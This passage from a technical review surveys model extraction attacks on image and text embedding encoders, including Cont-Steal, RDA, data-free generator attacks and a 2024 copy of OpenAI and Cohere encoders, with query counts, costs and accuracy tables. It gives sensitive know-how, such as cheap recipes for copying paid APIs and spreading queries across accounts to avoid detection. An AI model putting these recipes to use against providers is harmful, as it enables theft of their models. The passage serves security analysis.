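|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 10° | 30° | 90° | 0.020 | 0.55 |
| Copy B | 10° | 10° | 90° | 0.020 | 0.77 |
| Exact copy | 0° | 20° | 90° | 0 | 0.49 |
| Copy C | −5° | 25° | 90° | 0.005 | 0.35 |

The contrastive loss is lower for copy A than for copy B, as an attacker would want. It is also lower for copy C than for an exact copy, because C places the cat and the dog further apart than the target does. Turning a vector 5° away from its own target barely lowers their similarity, but it lowers the similarity to a neighbour 20° away on the other side much more. In a large batch, the pushes come from many directions and partly cancel, but the loss still tends to exaggerate separations. This can help a classifier but makes the copy less faithful.

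### What the contrast adds

Sha and colleagues trained ResNet-18 targets with the self-supervised methods SimCLR, MoCo, BYOL and SimSiam. In one test, they attacked a SimCLR target trained on CIFAR10, using STL10 for both the queries and the downstream task. The copy made with Cont-Steal reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with 45.7% for the copy made with plain regression and about 73% for the target.

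Plain regression lacks both augmentation and contrast, so this gap doesn't show which of the two mattered. The next table helps separate them. It gives accuracy on CIFAR10 for copies of a CIFAR10 encoder. InfoNCE here is the attack by Dziedzic and colleagues, which Sha and colleagues describe as using no augmentation and fewer negative pairs.

| Attack | CIFAR10 queries | STL10 queries |
|---|---|---|
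| Plain regression | 79.0 | 50.0 |
| StolenEncoder (augmentation, no contrast) | 80.8 | 76.7 |
| InfoNCE (contrast, no augmentation) | 82.8 | 79.7 |
| Cont-Steal (both) | 85.4 | 82.8 |

With STL10 queries, either component alone recovers most of the performance that plain regression loses. Cont-Steal leads StolenEncoder by about six points, far less than the 26-point gap in the headline comparison.

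The negative pairs seem essential to Cont-Steal. Removing one group of them cut agreement with a BYOL target from 81.7% to 31.4%. Agreement is the share of test images to which classifiers built on the copy and on the target assign the same label. The removed pairs are described in the paper's text as those within the copy, but in its table as those between the copy and the target. The table is more plausible, because InfoNCE also lacks the pairs within the copy and came within about three points of Cont-Steal.

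Sha and colleagues also compared stealing an encoder with stealing a classifier built on it, using plain regression for the encoder. When the attacker queried with CIFAR10 images, the copy's agreement with the target was 78.5% when trained on embeddings and 71.2% when trained on labels. With photographs of house numbers as queries, agreement was 50.7% from embeddings and 19.2% from labels. With STL10 queries, a copy trained on confidence scores reached 35.9% accuracy, against 50.0% for one trained on embeddings.

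This comparison probably favours the encoder attack, because its attacker also gets labelled CIFAR10 images to train a final layer, and the paper describes no such step for the stolen classifier. But Dziedzic and colleagues did retrain the stolen classifier's last layer and still found embeddings more useful, so the conclusion that encoders leak more than classifiers holds.

### RDA averages the target's answers

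Cont-Steal sends a new view of every image to the target in every epoch. Wu and colleagues designed RDA (Refine, Discriminate and Align) to reduce the number of queries by collecting all the target's outputs before training starts.

In the "refine" step, the attacker cuts and alters each image x_i in n ways, ten by default, and queries the target with each version. The average of the returned vectors is the image's prototype:

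$$p_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n} f\big(A_c(x_i)\big)$$

The attacker stores the prototypes and sends no further queries. During training, the copy embeds five freshly altered versions of each image per epoch. The "discriminate" term is a contrastive loss much like Cont-Steal's, with prototypes in place of the target's vectors. The "align" term pulls each of the copy's vectors u towards its own prototype in both length and angle:

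$$\mathcal{L}_A = \log \|u-p\|^2 - \log s(u,p)$$

where s is the cosine similarity rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The logarithm makes the attack care more about small remaining errors. Reducing the squared distance from 0.4 to 0.3 lowers the first term by 0.29, while going from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers it by only 0.12. Replacing the logarithms with a plain difference cost between 0.8 and 3.9 points on four test tasks, averaged over three runs.

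A prototype is a steadier training target than the vector of a single crop, but it is not a vector the API would return for the image. Averaging also reduces length. If ten vectors of length 1 have an average pairwise similarity of 0.6, their mean has length 0.8. A copy that fits the prototypes perfectly would therefore not reproduce the target's vectors or their lengths.

### Queries for 2,500 images and 100 epochs

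Wu and colleagues ran four attacks on a CIFAR10 encoder with the same 2,500 images from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The last column gives the share of the target's accuracy that the copy kept, averaged over seven downstream tasks. The costs are based on Clarifai's price of $3.20 per 1,000 queries.

| Attack | What the target receives | Queries | Cost | Accuracy kept |
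|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain regression | Each original image once | 2,500 | $8 | 64.0% |
| StolenEncoder | Each original image once | 2,500 | $8 | 82.1% |
| Cont-Steal | A fresh view of each image in every epoch | 250,000 | $800 | 88.5% |
| RDA, one view | Each original image once | 2,500 | $8 | 89.8% |
| RDA, ten views | Ten altered views of each image, before training | 25,000 | $80 | 93.7% |

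Cont-Steal's published cost looks doubtful. Sha and colleagues put the attack at about $12, compared with $59 for training the SimCLR encoder from scratch. Queries account for $10 of the $12, which at their price of $1 per 1,000 buys 10,000 queries, enough to send 10,000 images once each. But their algorithm as written sends a new view of each image in every epoch, so 100 epochs would take a million queries and cost $1,000, about 17 times as much as training from scratch. An attacker could reuse one stored view per image, but that would be a different attack from the published algorithm.

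RDA does surprisingly well with one view per image. This version relies on the vector of the original image, which the RDA paper criticises StolenEncoder for doing, and sends the same queries as StolenEncoder, yet it keeps 7.7 points more of the target's accuracy. It has no averaged prototypes, so the improvement must come from the loss and from the way the attacker alters the images for the copy. Adding prototypes gains about four more points but takes ten times as many queries.

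An attacker with plenty of images gains more from querying new images than from querying more views of old ones. With 2,500 queries, RDA's copy scored 76.4% on CIFAR10 using 2,500 images with one view each, 71.4% using 1,250 images with two views, and 65.4% using 500 images with five views. StolenEncoder scored 72.0% with 2,500 images. With 25,000 queries, RDA scored 78.5% using 2,500 images, and StolenEncoder scored 76.2% using 25,000. Wu and colleagues don't report a result for RDA on 25,000 images with one view each, which would probably have scored higher, judging by the 2,500-query results. Prototypes therefore suit an attacker who has few images but can make extra queries.

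On harder tasks, the newer attacks did much better than StolenEncoder. In classifying 101 types of food, Cont-Steal's copy reached 79.3% of the target's accuracy and RDA's reached 79.8%, about twice the percentage for StolenEncoder's copy. In classifying bird species, they reached only 54.9% and 57.4%.

RDA also costs more against large encoders. For CLIP, Wu and colleagues used ten views of each of 60,000 images, and those 600,000 queries would cost $1,920 at Clarifai's price. The copy kept between 81% and 97% of CLIP's accuracy on digits, clothing, traffic signs and house numbers. Sending ten near-identical crops of each image may attract a provider's attention, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, though an attacker could spread them over several accounts.

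### Which images the attacker needs

Sha and colleagues claim that Cont-Steal works well whatever the source of the query images. With STL10 queries against the SimCLR encoder, it reached 83.2% agreement, more than the 78.1% that plain regression got with the target's own training images. But STL10 is an easy test, since nine of its ten labelled classes also appear in CIFAR10. Against a CIFAR10 encoder trained with BYOL, Cont-Steal's agreement was 84.4% with CIFAR10 queries, 81.7% with STL10 queries, 65.5% with house numbers and 64.7% with pictures of clothing. In this case, not knowing the training set lowered agreement by less than 3 points, while using images from a narrow domain lowered it by almost 20.

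Their attack on CLIP fits this only partly. Querying with images of clothing again did badly, with 59.8% agreement, but images of house numbers reached 89.3%, as good as CIFAR10 images. A copy that has seen only digits has little chance to learn what distinguishes a cat from a truck, so the 89.3% result needs to be independently replicated before anyone relies on it.

In RDA's experiments, variety in the query images was more useful than resemblance to the attacker's target task. Copies made with traffic signs as queries scored 54.8% on traffic signs, compared with 59.3% for copies made with CIFAR10 images and 62.8% for those made with Tiny ImageNet. House numbers were likewise the worst of four query sets for recognising house numbers.

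Access to the right inputs can also make contrastive terms unnecessary. In *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models*, Xu, Qian and colleagues (2025) attacked GraphCLIP, which embeds a node of a network, such as a paper in a citation graph, together with its neighbourhood. A copy trained by plain regression had an average accuracy over seven datasets 0.15 points below the target's and took 0.07% of the target's training time. In this scenario, called full extraction, the attacker can query without limit and has the public graphs the provider trained on, but lacks the provider's private text descriptions of them. The study also defines harder scenarios in which the budget is limited, the training graphs are unknown, or most node attributes are missing and the attacker invents them.

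### Attacks without any images

An attacker with no suitable inputs can train a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020) describes the procedure for classifiers. The generator learns to make images on which the copy's outputs differ from the target's, and the copy learns to match the target on those images. Training alternates between the two networks until the query budget runs out.

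The copy's turn is ordinary extraction. The generator's turn is harder, because improving an image x requires knowing how the disagreement L(x) changes with each pixel. That depends on the target's internal gradients, which the API doesn't reveal. The attacker can estimate them by changing the image slightly in m random directions u_j and querying again:

$$\nabla_x L(x) \approx \frac{d}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{L(x+\epsilon u_j)-L(x)}{\epsilon}\,u_j$$

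Here d is the number of values in the image, ε is a small step and each u_j has length 1. *MAZE* (2020) explains that attackers estimate the gradient at the image, rather than at the generator's weights, because the number of queries grows with the number of values to adjust. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 values, while the generator has millions of weights. Backpropagation then carries the gradient from the image into the generator without further queries.

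Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2025) brought this approach to encoders in *Data-Free Encoder Stealing Attack in Self-supervised Learning*. Their attack, DaES, trains a generator with estimated gradients and trains the copy to minimise the distance between its embeddings and the target's. In the abstract, they report accuracy up to 6.20% above the previous state of the art across several encoders and datasets, but give no query count.

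Judging from the procedure, the query count is probably high. With batches of B images, a round with n_G generator steps, each testing m directions, and n_S copy steps takes B(n_G(m + 1) + n_S) queries. With batches of 100, one generator step testing ten directions and five copy steps, each round takes 1,600 queries, so RDA's entire budget of 25,000 would run out in the sixteenth round. A longer embedding doesn't help with the generator steps, because each extra query still tests only one direction among 3,072. Images of 224 by 224 pixels have 49 times as many directions.

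Ordinary image files add another difficulty because they store each colour value as one of 256 levels. A small change spread over 3,072 values mostly disappears in the rounding, so the attacker has to make larger changes and gets a cruder estimate.

Zhang and colleagues justify the approach by arguing that images similar to the provider's private data are expensive and hard to obtain. The Tiny ImageNet experiments weaken that argument for everyday photographs, since 2,500 public images were enough for RDA. The argument is stronger for specialised inputs such as medical scans, where a public collection may not cover the kinds of images the encoder was trained on.

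An attacker can also generate queries without gradients from the target. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) uses diffusion models, a common type of image generator, to generate queries for attacking classifiers. It reports that the adversarially trained generators used in earlier attacks tend to collapse when data are scarce. If the attacker starts with a public diffusion model, each synthetic image uses one query, the same as a photograph.

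Choosing queries from a large pool has received more attention for classifiers than for encoders. The survey by Zhao and colleagues describes ActiveThief, which picks the inputs expected to be most informative. For a classifier, nearly equal class probabilities are an obvious sign of an informative input, but an embedding has no equivalent. One substitute would be to cluster the pool with a public encoder and query a few images from each cluster. Wu and colleagues suggest a related use of clustering for future work, in which similar images would share one prototype. Later work by Ren and colleagues, most of whom also worked on DaES, addresses deliberately altered outputs rather than the choice of queries.

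### When negative pairs do harm

RDA compares copies trained with the aligning loss alone to copies trained with both the aligning and contrastive losses. Adding the contrastive loss raised accuracy on traffic signs from 56.0% to 62.8% but lowered it on house numbers from 76.7% to 73.7%. The average gain over seven tasks was 0.7 points. A contrastive loss makes a larger difference when the alternative is squared error without augmentation, as in Cont-Steal's comparisons, than when the attacker already has a good loss and good training targets.

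The contrastive term is also risky when the target doesn't spread its embeddings evenly, because negative pairs push the copy's embeddings apart even where the target's are close together. CLIP's image vectors form tighter groups than those of an encoder trained on images alone, so Wu and colleagues gave the aligning loss 20 times the weight of the contrastive term when they attacked CLIP. An attacker can plot the returned vectors and adjust the weights in the same way without extra queries.

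Near-duplicates cause the most direct damage. If a batch contains two photographs of the same dog, the loss treats them as a negative pair and pushes them apart, even if the target gives them a similarity of 0.98. A low temperature concentrates the push on such pairs. At RDA's setting of τ = 0.07, a negative with similarity 0.98 weighs about 69,000 times as much as one with similarity 0.2. Narrow query sets have a milder form of the problem. In a batch of 100 house-number photographs, the loss treats roughly ten other 7s as negatives for each picture of a 7, which may partly explain why house numbers made such poor queries.

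Larger batches are more likely to contain near-duplicates, which may explain why Cont-Steal's agreement fell from 82.7% with batches of 16 images to 81.3% with 128 and 77.5% with 256. SimCLR, by contrast, recommended very large batches. The drop could also have another cause, since larger batches mean fewer updates to the copy's weights when the number of epochs is fixed.

The attacker can avoid this problem by using the target's stored vectors. Before training, they can compare the vectors and drop any negative pair whose similarity exceeds a threshold. They can also train the copy to reproduce the target's similarity for each pair, such as 0.98 for the two dogs and 0.2 for a dog and a truck. This uses the relations between images without pushing everything apart, and an exact copy would have the lowest possible loss. Avoiding the problem matters most for search, where the ranking often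 depends on small differences between similar documents. A contrastive loss has done worse in attacks on text embeddings.

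## Copying commercial text embedding models

Companies buy text encoders largely for search, which is a harder test of a copy than recognising digits or clothing. In the first attacks on text encoders, researchers copied models they had trained themselves and tested the copies on classification. A later study copied two commercial encoders and tested the copies on search.

### Sentence encoders of a known design

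Dziedzic, Boenisch and colleagues (2023), in *Sentence Embedding Encoders Are Easy to Steal but Hard to Defend*, extended extraction from images to sentences. Their attack needed as few as one query for every 40 examples in the target's training data, and much less computation than training the target. According to *Can't Hide Behind the API* (Tamber, Xian and Lin, 2024), each target was one of three public language models (TinyBERT, BERT base or RoBERTa large) trained further on natural language inference data, which consists of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second. The tests came from SentEval, a 2018 benchmark that Tamber and colleagues consider too simple for modern encoders.

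Later papers differ on how much this attacker knows. According to Tamber and colleagues, the attack assumes full knowledge of the target's architecture and training data. *Embedding Inference Attack* assumes less. The attacker may learn the architecture family from the API, and picks a public model with the same architecture, or at least the same vector length. The training sentences can come from any public source. In both accounts, the attacker can start from a public model similar to the one the target was built from.

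BERT had already learned from a large amount of text before anyone fine-tuned it, and the attacker starts with the benefit of that training. The count of training examples behind the one-fortieth figure probably covers only the fine-tuning sentences. If so, the figure compares the number of examples used to imitate the fine-tuning with the number used to do it, and leaves out the pretraining.

### The attack on OpenAI and Cohere

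Tamber and colleagues dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the target model's design. They used the paid APIs to attack OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Cohere's embed-english-v3.0, which were the companies' flagship encoders at the time. Neither company had disclosed how it built its encoder.

Tamber and colleagues queried the models with texts from MS MARCO, a public collection of 8.8 million web passages and 809,000 search queries from Microsoft's Bing. They removed passages that only repeated the beginning or end of another and set aside 500,000 texts to monitor training, which left about 8.7 million pairs of text and vector. At the two companies' prices, the bill corresponds to roughly 73 tokens per text.

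Each copy began as BERT base, with 110 million weights, or BERT large, with 340 million. BERT produces one vector per token, and averaging these gives a single vector h of 768 numbers for BERT base or 1,024 for BERT large. Cohere's vectors have 1,024 numbers and OpenAI's have 3,072, so the copy multiplies h by a matrix W, which it learns along with its other weights:

$$s = Wh$$

For BERT base and OpenAI's encoder, W has 3,072 rows and 768 columns. Training minimises the negative average cosine similarity between the copy's vectors s and the target's vectors t:

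$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{t_i\cdot s_i}{\|t_i\|\,\|s_i\|}$$

Cohere's API, like OpenAI's, returns vectors of length 1, so matching the direction is enough.

Cohere's encoder treats search queries and documents differently, and customers declare which kind of text they are sending. OpenAI's encoder makes no such distinction. For both targets, Tamber and colleagues put the word "Query" or "Document" before each text they gave the copy.

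Training ran on one graphics card, rented at $0.74 an hour. BERT base took 104 hours for 50 passes through the data, and BERT large took 268 hours for 40 passes.

| Target and copy | Vectors from the API | Graphics card | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere, BERT base | $68 | $77 | $145 |
| Cohere, BERT large | $68 | $198 | $266 |
| OpenAI, BERT base | $88 | $77 | $165 |
| OpenAI, BERT large | $88 | $198 | $286 |

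The totals leave out trial runs and the cost of testing. But Cohere had published its embeddings of MS MARCO, so an attacker could have avoided paying much of the $68.

### How well the copies searched

Tamber and colleagues measured search quality mainly by nDCG@10, which scores the first ten results from 0 to 100 and gives more credit for relevant documents near the top. If a query has only one relevant document, ranking it first scores 100, second 63 and tenth 29.

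The evaluation used two groups of tests. In the TREC Deep Learning tests from 2019 and 2020, models search the MS MARCO passages, so the copies had trained on very similar text. BEIR is a collection of search tests on other material, including biomedical papers, financial questions and fact-checking. On the TREC tests, the BERT-large copy of Cohere's encoder averaged 71.8, compared with 71.1 for its target. The copy of OpenAI's encoder scored 68.8, compared with 71.7 for its target.

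The copies lost more on BEIR. The table gives average nDCG@10 over 17 datasets for three ways of using a copy. In the first, the copy encodes the search queries and the target encodes the passages. The second reverses the roles, and in the third the copy encodes both.

| Target and copy | Target alone | Copy encodes queries | Copy encodes passages | Copy encodes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere, BERT base | 52.8 | 51.5 | 46.2 | 45.9 |
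| Cohere, BERT large | 52.8 | 51.9 | 47.3 | 47.1 |
| OpenAI, BERT base | 52.5 | 45.6 | 47.4 | 43.5 |
| OpenAI, BERT large | 52.5 | 47.4 | 49.7 | 46.7 |

Used alone, each BERT-large copy kept an average of 89% of its target's score, but the results varied widely from test to test. On news articles from the Robust04 test, the copy of Cohere's encoder scored 53.9 and the target 54.1. On FEVER, which asks for Wikipedia passages that support or refute a claim, the same copy scored 70.7 and the target 89.0. The copy of OpenAI's encoder did worst on multi-step questions and finance, trailing its target by about 15 points on each. An attacker interested in finance could add financial texts to the query set, but Tamber and colleagues left broader training data to future work.

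The copies did better at finding relevant documents than at ranking them. The BERT-large copy of Cohere's encoder found an average of 61.6% of the relevant documents in its first 100 results, compared with 64.3% for the target. For OpenAI, the figures were 61.8% and 66.8%. The copy's ranking errors would matter less in the many search systems that pass their first results to a second model, called a reranker, which sorts them again.

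Using the copy to encode only the search queries, while the target encodes the documents, is also a strict test of fidelity, because a copy whose vectors were rotated relative to the target's would fail it. The copy of Cohere's encoder kept 98% of the target's score in this test, so its query vectors must lie close to the target's.

### Why errors add up when the copy encodes both sides

Let q and p be the target's vectors for a search query and a passage, and let the copy return q + δ and p + η, where δ and η are its errors. When the copy encodes both, the similarity becomes

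$$(q+\delta)\cdot(p+\eta) = q\cdot p + \delta\cdot p + q\cdot\eta + \delta\cdot\eta$$

Let q and p be the original model's vectors for the search query and the passage, and δ and η the copy's errors in those vectors. The error in the similarity is δ·p if the copy encodes only the query, and q·η if it encodes only the passage. If the copy encodes both, the error is the sum of these two terms and δ·η, which is why Tamber and colleagues expected the errors to compound. If the first two terms are independent and equal in size, and we ignore the small δ·η term, the typical error in a similarity would grow by a factor of about 1.4.

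The scores only partly fit this. For the BERT-large copy of OpenAI's encoder, replacing the search-query vectors lowered the score by 5.1 points and replacing the passage vectors lowered it by 2.8, but replacing both lowered it by only 5.8. On the TREC-COVID test, the copy scored 59.9 when it encoded only the search queries and 68.7 when it encoded both. This is probably because the query and passage vectors share some errors. If the copy shifts all texts on a subject in the same direction, their vectors stay close to each other but move away from the target's.

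For Cohere, almost all the loss came from the passages. The copy had trained on about eleven times as many passages as search queries, so a shortage of training passages doesn't explain this. For OpenAI, the search queries caused the larger loss, and the paper gives no reason for the difference.

### How many pairs the attacker needs

Tamber and colleagues also trained BERT-base copies on smaller random samples of the pairs. These are the average scores on the TREC tests, with the copy encoding both the queries and the documents.

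| Target | 100,000 pairs | 400,000 pairs | 8.7 million pairs | Target alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 67.5 | 69.8 | 71.4 | 71.1 |
| OpenAI | 59.4 | 64.9 | 68.6 | 71.7 |

The copy of Cohere's encoder reached 95% of the target's score with 100,000 pairs. Training took six hours, so this copy cost about $5, including less than a dollar for the vectors. The OpenAI copy reached 83% with the same number of pairs and was still clearly improving at 8.7 million.

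These tests favour the small copies because the searches use the same collection that supplied the training texts. A second comparison for Cohere adds four BEIR datasets to the two TREC tests. Across all six, the target averaged 59.1 and the copy averaged 52.1 when trained on 100,000 pairs. Training on 8.7 million pairs raised the copy's average to 55.4, which closed less than half of the gap.

### Contrastive losses on text

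Tamber and colleagues tried Cont-Steal's contrastive loss on the same six tests, using 100,000 pairs from Cohere. Sha and colleagues had not stated their temperature, so Tamber and colleagues tested two values common for search encoders. The copy scored 47.1 at τ = 0.05 and 21.2 at τ = 0.01, compared with 52.1 for the cosine loss.

They suggest that pushing vectors apart may do harm when the texts are similar. But their batches held 256 texts from a random sample of 100,000, so near-duplicates can have appeared in only a few batches. Another possible explanation is the low temperature. Suppose the copy's vector has a similarity of 0.6 to the target's vector for the same text and 0.4 to each of the 510 negatives in the batch. At τ = 0.01 the loss is then about one millionth, so training almost stops, although 0.6 is far from an exact match. At τ = 0.05 the loss is still 2.3 and training continues.

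If this explanation is right, a higher temperature might work even better. Wu and colleagues used 0.07 for images, which this experiment did not test. The results therefore show that the cosine loss is the safer choice for text, because it has no temperature to tune, but they don't show that a contrastive loss is useless.

*Giga-Embeddings* (2026) applies similarity matching to text, using a larger model to train a smaller one. For each search query, it converts the larger model's similarity scores between the query and a set of candidate texts into a probability distribution, and trains the smaller model to produce the same distribution. Because the method needs only similarity scores, an attacker could compute them from vectors returned by an API, and the two models' vectors can have different numbers of dimensions. But the method doesn't make the copy's vectors point in the same directions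 as the target's, so a copy trained only this way could not search an index built with the target.

### Shorter vectors and two targets

An attacker can remove the matrix W after training and search with the shorter vector h. On the six tests, the BERT-base copy of OpenAI's encoder scored 53.8 with 768 dimensions and 53.3 with the full 3,072. The copy of Cohere's encoder scored 55.3 with 768 dimensions and 55.4 with the full 1,024. Removing W gives the attacker a smaller index with almost no change in search quality, but the attacker can't use h to search an index that the target built.

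Tamber and colleagues also copied both targets at once by joining Cohere's 1,024 numbers and OpenAI's 3,072 into one vector for each text. Since both parts have length 1, the cosine similarity of two joined vectors is the average of the two encoders' similarities. Searching with the joined vectors from the APIs scored 62.6 on the six tests, compared with 59.1 for Cohere's encoder alone and 60.2 for OpenAI's.

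A BERT-large copy of the joined Cohere and OpenAI vectors scored 57.7, one point more than a copy of Cohere's encoder alone (56.7) and 2.7 more than a copy of OpenAI's (55.0). The paper says the combined copy often beat either API model alone. It beat at least one of them on four of the six tests, but both on only one. Using vectors from both companies would also raise the cost of the attack from under $300 to about $354.

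Developers have since openly trained encoders using several source models. *Jasper and Stella* (2024) trains a small encoder on the outputs of several larger ones in four stages. *Learning Task-Agnostic Representations through Multi-Teacher Distillation* (2025) uses four downloadable encoders with up to 7 billion weights to train small ones, and reports that its 109-million-weight encoder outperformed models three times its size. These projects make it more plausible that an attacker could combine several targets, but their developers did not have to work through a paid API.

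### Was Cohere's encoder easier to copy because of BERT?

Cohere's encoder was easier to copy than OpenAI's on the TREC tests. Tamber and colleagues suspect that Cohere started from a version of BERT, as their copies did. They note that Cohere's public tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, uses BERT's software class. The encoder also accepts at most 512 tokens, as BERT does, and its vectors have 1,024 numbers, as BERT large's do. OpenAI's encoder accepts 8,192 tokens and returns 3,072 numbers, which makes BERT unlikely. Tamber and colleagues advise companies to start from a model that attackers can't guess.

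The clues suggest that the target uses BERT's architecture, but a company can train a network with that architecture from scratch. The copy and the target would then share a vocabulary and an architecture but would never have had the same weights.

The BEIR results also fit the explanation poorly. If the backbone were the reason, Cohere's advantage should be largest when the attacker uses BERT large, which matches Cohere's vector length. Copies built on BERT base kept 86.9% of Cohere's score and 82.9% of OpenAI's. With BERT large, they kept 89.2% and 89.0%, so the advantage nearly disappeared. When the copies encoded only the passages, the BERT-large copy of OpenAI's encoder kept 94.7% of the original's score, compared with 89.6% for the copy of Cohere's.

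Vector length could account for some of the difference on the TREC tests. The copy of OpenAI's encoder must predict three times as many numbers, and because W expands a shorter vector, the copy's outputs can fill only part of the 3,072-dimensional space. *Fantastic (small) Retrievers and How to Train Them* (2025), which trained small encoders on the vectors of an open one, also suggests that a simple distance loss may work poorly when the two vector lengths are far apart, but does not test this. An attacker could test it without any new queries by cutting the stored OpenAI vectors, which still work when shortened, to 1,024 numbers and training a new copy on them, which would remove the difference in length.

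Tamber and colleagues used BERT for every copy, so their results can't separate the effect of the backbone from the other differences between the targets. To test the backbone directly, one could copy each target twice, starting once from BERT and once from a non-BERT model of the same size. If Cohere's advantage appeared only with BERT, the backbone explanation would hold.

### What the vectors added

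An attacker who wants a good search encoder can download one instead of copying a commercial model. Tamber and colleagues cite an encoder that Merrick and colleagues trained from BERT base, which averaged 55.1 on the retrieval tests of MTEB, a standard benchmark for text embeddings. Tamber and colleagues' own BERT-large copies averaged about 47 on BEIR, but the two averages cover different datasets. OpenAI reports 55.4 on MTEB for its encoder, which scored 52.5 on Tamber and colleagues' BEIR tests, and Cohere reports 55.0 for its encoder, which scored 52.8 on the same BEIR tests.

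MTEB's retrieval average covers 15 datasets, 13 of which are also in BEIR's average. Both BERT-large copies average 49.0 on those 13, compared with 54.9 for OpenAI's encoder and 55.4 for Cohere's. The free encoder averages 55.1 on all 15. If it averaged only 49.0 on the shared 13, it would need to average about 95 on the other two, which is implausible. It is almost certainly better at retrieval than the copies, despite being a third the size of BERT large.

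The comparison is still unfair to the attack in one respect, because the copies were trained only on MS MARCO texts, while Merrick and colleagues could choose any training data. A fairer control would train BERT on MS MARCO with the dataset's own relevance labels. Tamber and colleagues did not run this control, but they note that earlier encoders trained this way did worse on BEIR than BM25, a keyword-matching formula. The copies may well have learned something from the target's vectors that they wouldn't have learned from the labels.

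The attack makes little economic sense for someone who only wants good search results. A copy is useful for tasks that a different encoder can't do, however good it is. It can search an index already built with the target, which saves the customer money and keeps search queries private. It can also help a dishonest website owner write passages that rank highly on the copy, in the hope that they will rank highly on the target too. Tamber and colleagues mention this second use but did not test it.

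### The encoders on sale in 2026

OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) announced text-embedding-3-large in January, and OpenAI still sells it, so part of the attack targets a current product. In 2026, OpenAI emailed customers that the smaller text-embedding-3-small would be deprecated, then called this a mistake, according to messages customers quoted in the forum thread *Open Sourcing text-embedding-3-small after deprecation*.

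Other providers' current models differ more from the encoders that Tamber and colleagues attacked. The table draws on Cohere's *Announcing Embed Multimodal v4*, Cohere's Embed 5 documentation, and Google's *Gemini Embedding 2 model*.

| Encoder | Inputs | Longest text, in tokens | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere embed-english-v3.0 | Text | 512 | Probably of BERT's design |
| Cohere Embed 4 | Text, images | 128,000 | Undisclosed |
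| Cohere Embed 5 Pro | Text, images | 128,000 | About 2.4 billion weights |
| Cohere Embed 5 Fast | Text, images | 128,000 | About 1 billion weights |
| Gemini Embedding 2 | Text, images, video, audio, PDF | 8,192 | Built on Google's Gemini |

Against these encoders, an attacker can no longer assume that a matching public backbone exists. BERT large has a seventh as many weights as Embed 5 Pro and reads at most 512 tokens, so a copy built on it would have to truncate long documents. Longer texts also cost more to embed. Vercel's reseller listing, *Embed v4.0*, gives a price of $0.12 per million tokens. Embedding one million documents of 10,000 tokens each would therefore cost $1,200, far more than embedding the 8.7 million short texts in the 2024 attack.

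Copying only the search-query side avoids most of these problems, because search queries are short. If the encoder puts text and images in one space, a text-only copy could in principle search an index of photographs that the target has embedded. Nobody appears to have tested this on a commercial encoder.

Some providers now offer this arrangement themselves. Cohere recommends indexing documents with Embed 5 Pro and searching them with the faster Embed 5 Fast, which shares its embedding space. MongoDB's *The Voyage 4 series now available* describes the same approach for the encoders of Voyage AI, which MongoDB owns. The series includes *voyage-4-nano*, a small model with public weights, so customers can encode queries on their own hardware and use them to search an index built with the paid models.

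*LEAF* (2025) describes a public technique for training small encoders directly in the embedding space of a larger open model, so that the large model can encode documents and the small one can encode search queries.

No one seems to have published a copy of a commercial text encoder released in 2025 or 2026. *Embedding Inference Attack*, from July 2026, discusses only the 2023 and 2024 attacks in its review of work on stealing text encoders. However, it is still practical to collect the embeddings needed to train a copy. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* collected vectors for MS MARCO passages from text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and used them to train models that recover text from embeddings. An attacker could train a copy on the same kind of passage-vector pairs.

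### Contracts and detection

The provider's terms determine whether a customer may train a rival encoder on the returned vectors, and these terms differ between companies and change over time. They also bind only those who agree to them, and someone who downloads embeddings published by Cohere or someone else may never have opened an account. The position is clearer for voyage-4-nano because Voyage AI released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows people to modify and redistribute it.

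A provider would have trouble noticing a theft from its billing records. The attack on OpenAI sent $88 worth of ordinary web passages and search queries, much as a customer indexing a large website might. A lack of reported thefts would therefore be weak evidence that no one had stolen an encoder.

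## When the target is built on a public model: identification and fine-tuning

Tamber and colleagues guessed that Cohere's encoder was related to BERT but could not confirm it. An attacker who knows the public model behind a service can download it, run it on any input and see roughly what the target computes internally. Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, call this the grey-box case. The attacker only has to work out from the API's outputs what the provider added or changed.

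Most targets in this section return labels, probabilities or search results instead of embeddings, so the attacker can observe the encoder only through the outputs of whatever the provider has built on top of it.

Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further. A provider that starts from BERT adds a small classification layer, or head, and trains it on private examples. It can train BERT's own weights at the same time or leave them unchanged ("frozen"). An attacker can also fine-tune the same public model on the target's outputs.

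Some providers also sell fine-tuning as a service. They train a hidden model on examples the customer chooses and uploads, then charge for access to the result without releasing the weights. None of the experiments in this section used such a service, so they don't show whether it would leak more than an ordinary API.

Horwitz and colleagues (2024) studied how to recover the weights a model had before fine-tuning, given several released fine-tuned versions of it. Their method needs the fine-tuned weights, so it can't be used on a model that only answers queries.

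### Copying BERT services with random words

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, fine-tuned BERT-large for four tasks and then attacked the resulting models. Their attacker had none of the targets' training data and fine-tuned the public BERT-large on the targets' answers to queries. Some queries were random words from Wikipedia's vocabulary, and others were real Wikipedia text.

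For tasks with two inputs, the attacker needed a rule to connect them. The MNLI task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, so the attacker made the second sentence by replacing three words of the first. The SQuAD task is to answer questions about a passage, so the attacker made each question by stringing together words from the passage, putting a word like "what" in front and adding a question mark.

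The table gives accuracy in per cent. For SQuAD it gives F1, which measures the overlap between the given answer and the correct one.

| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Target | Copy, random words | Copy, Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 91.4 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 |
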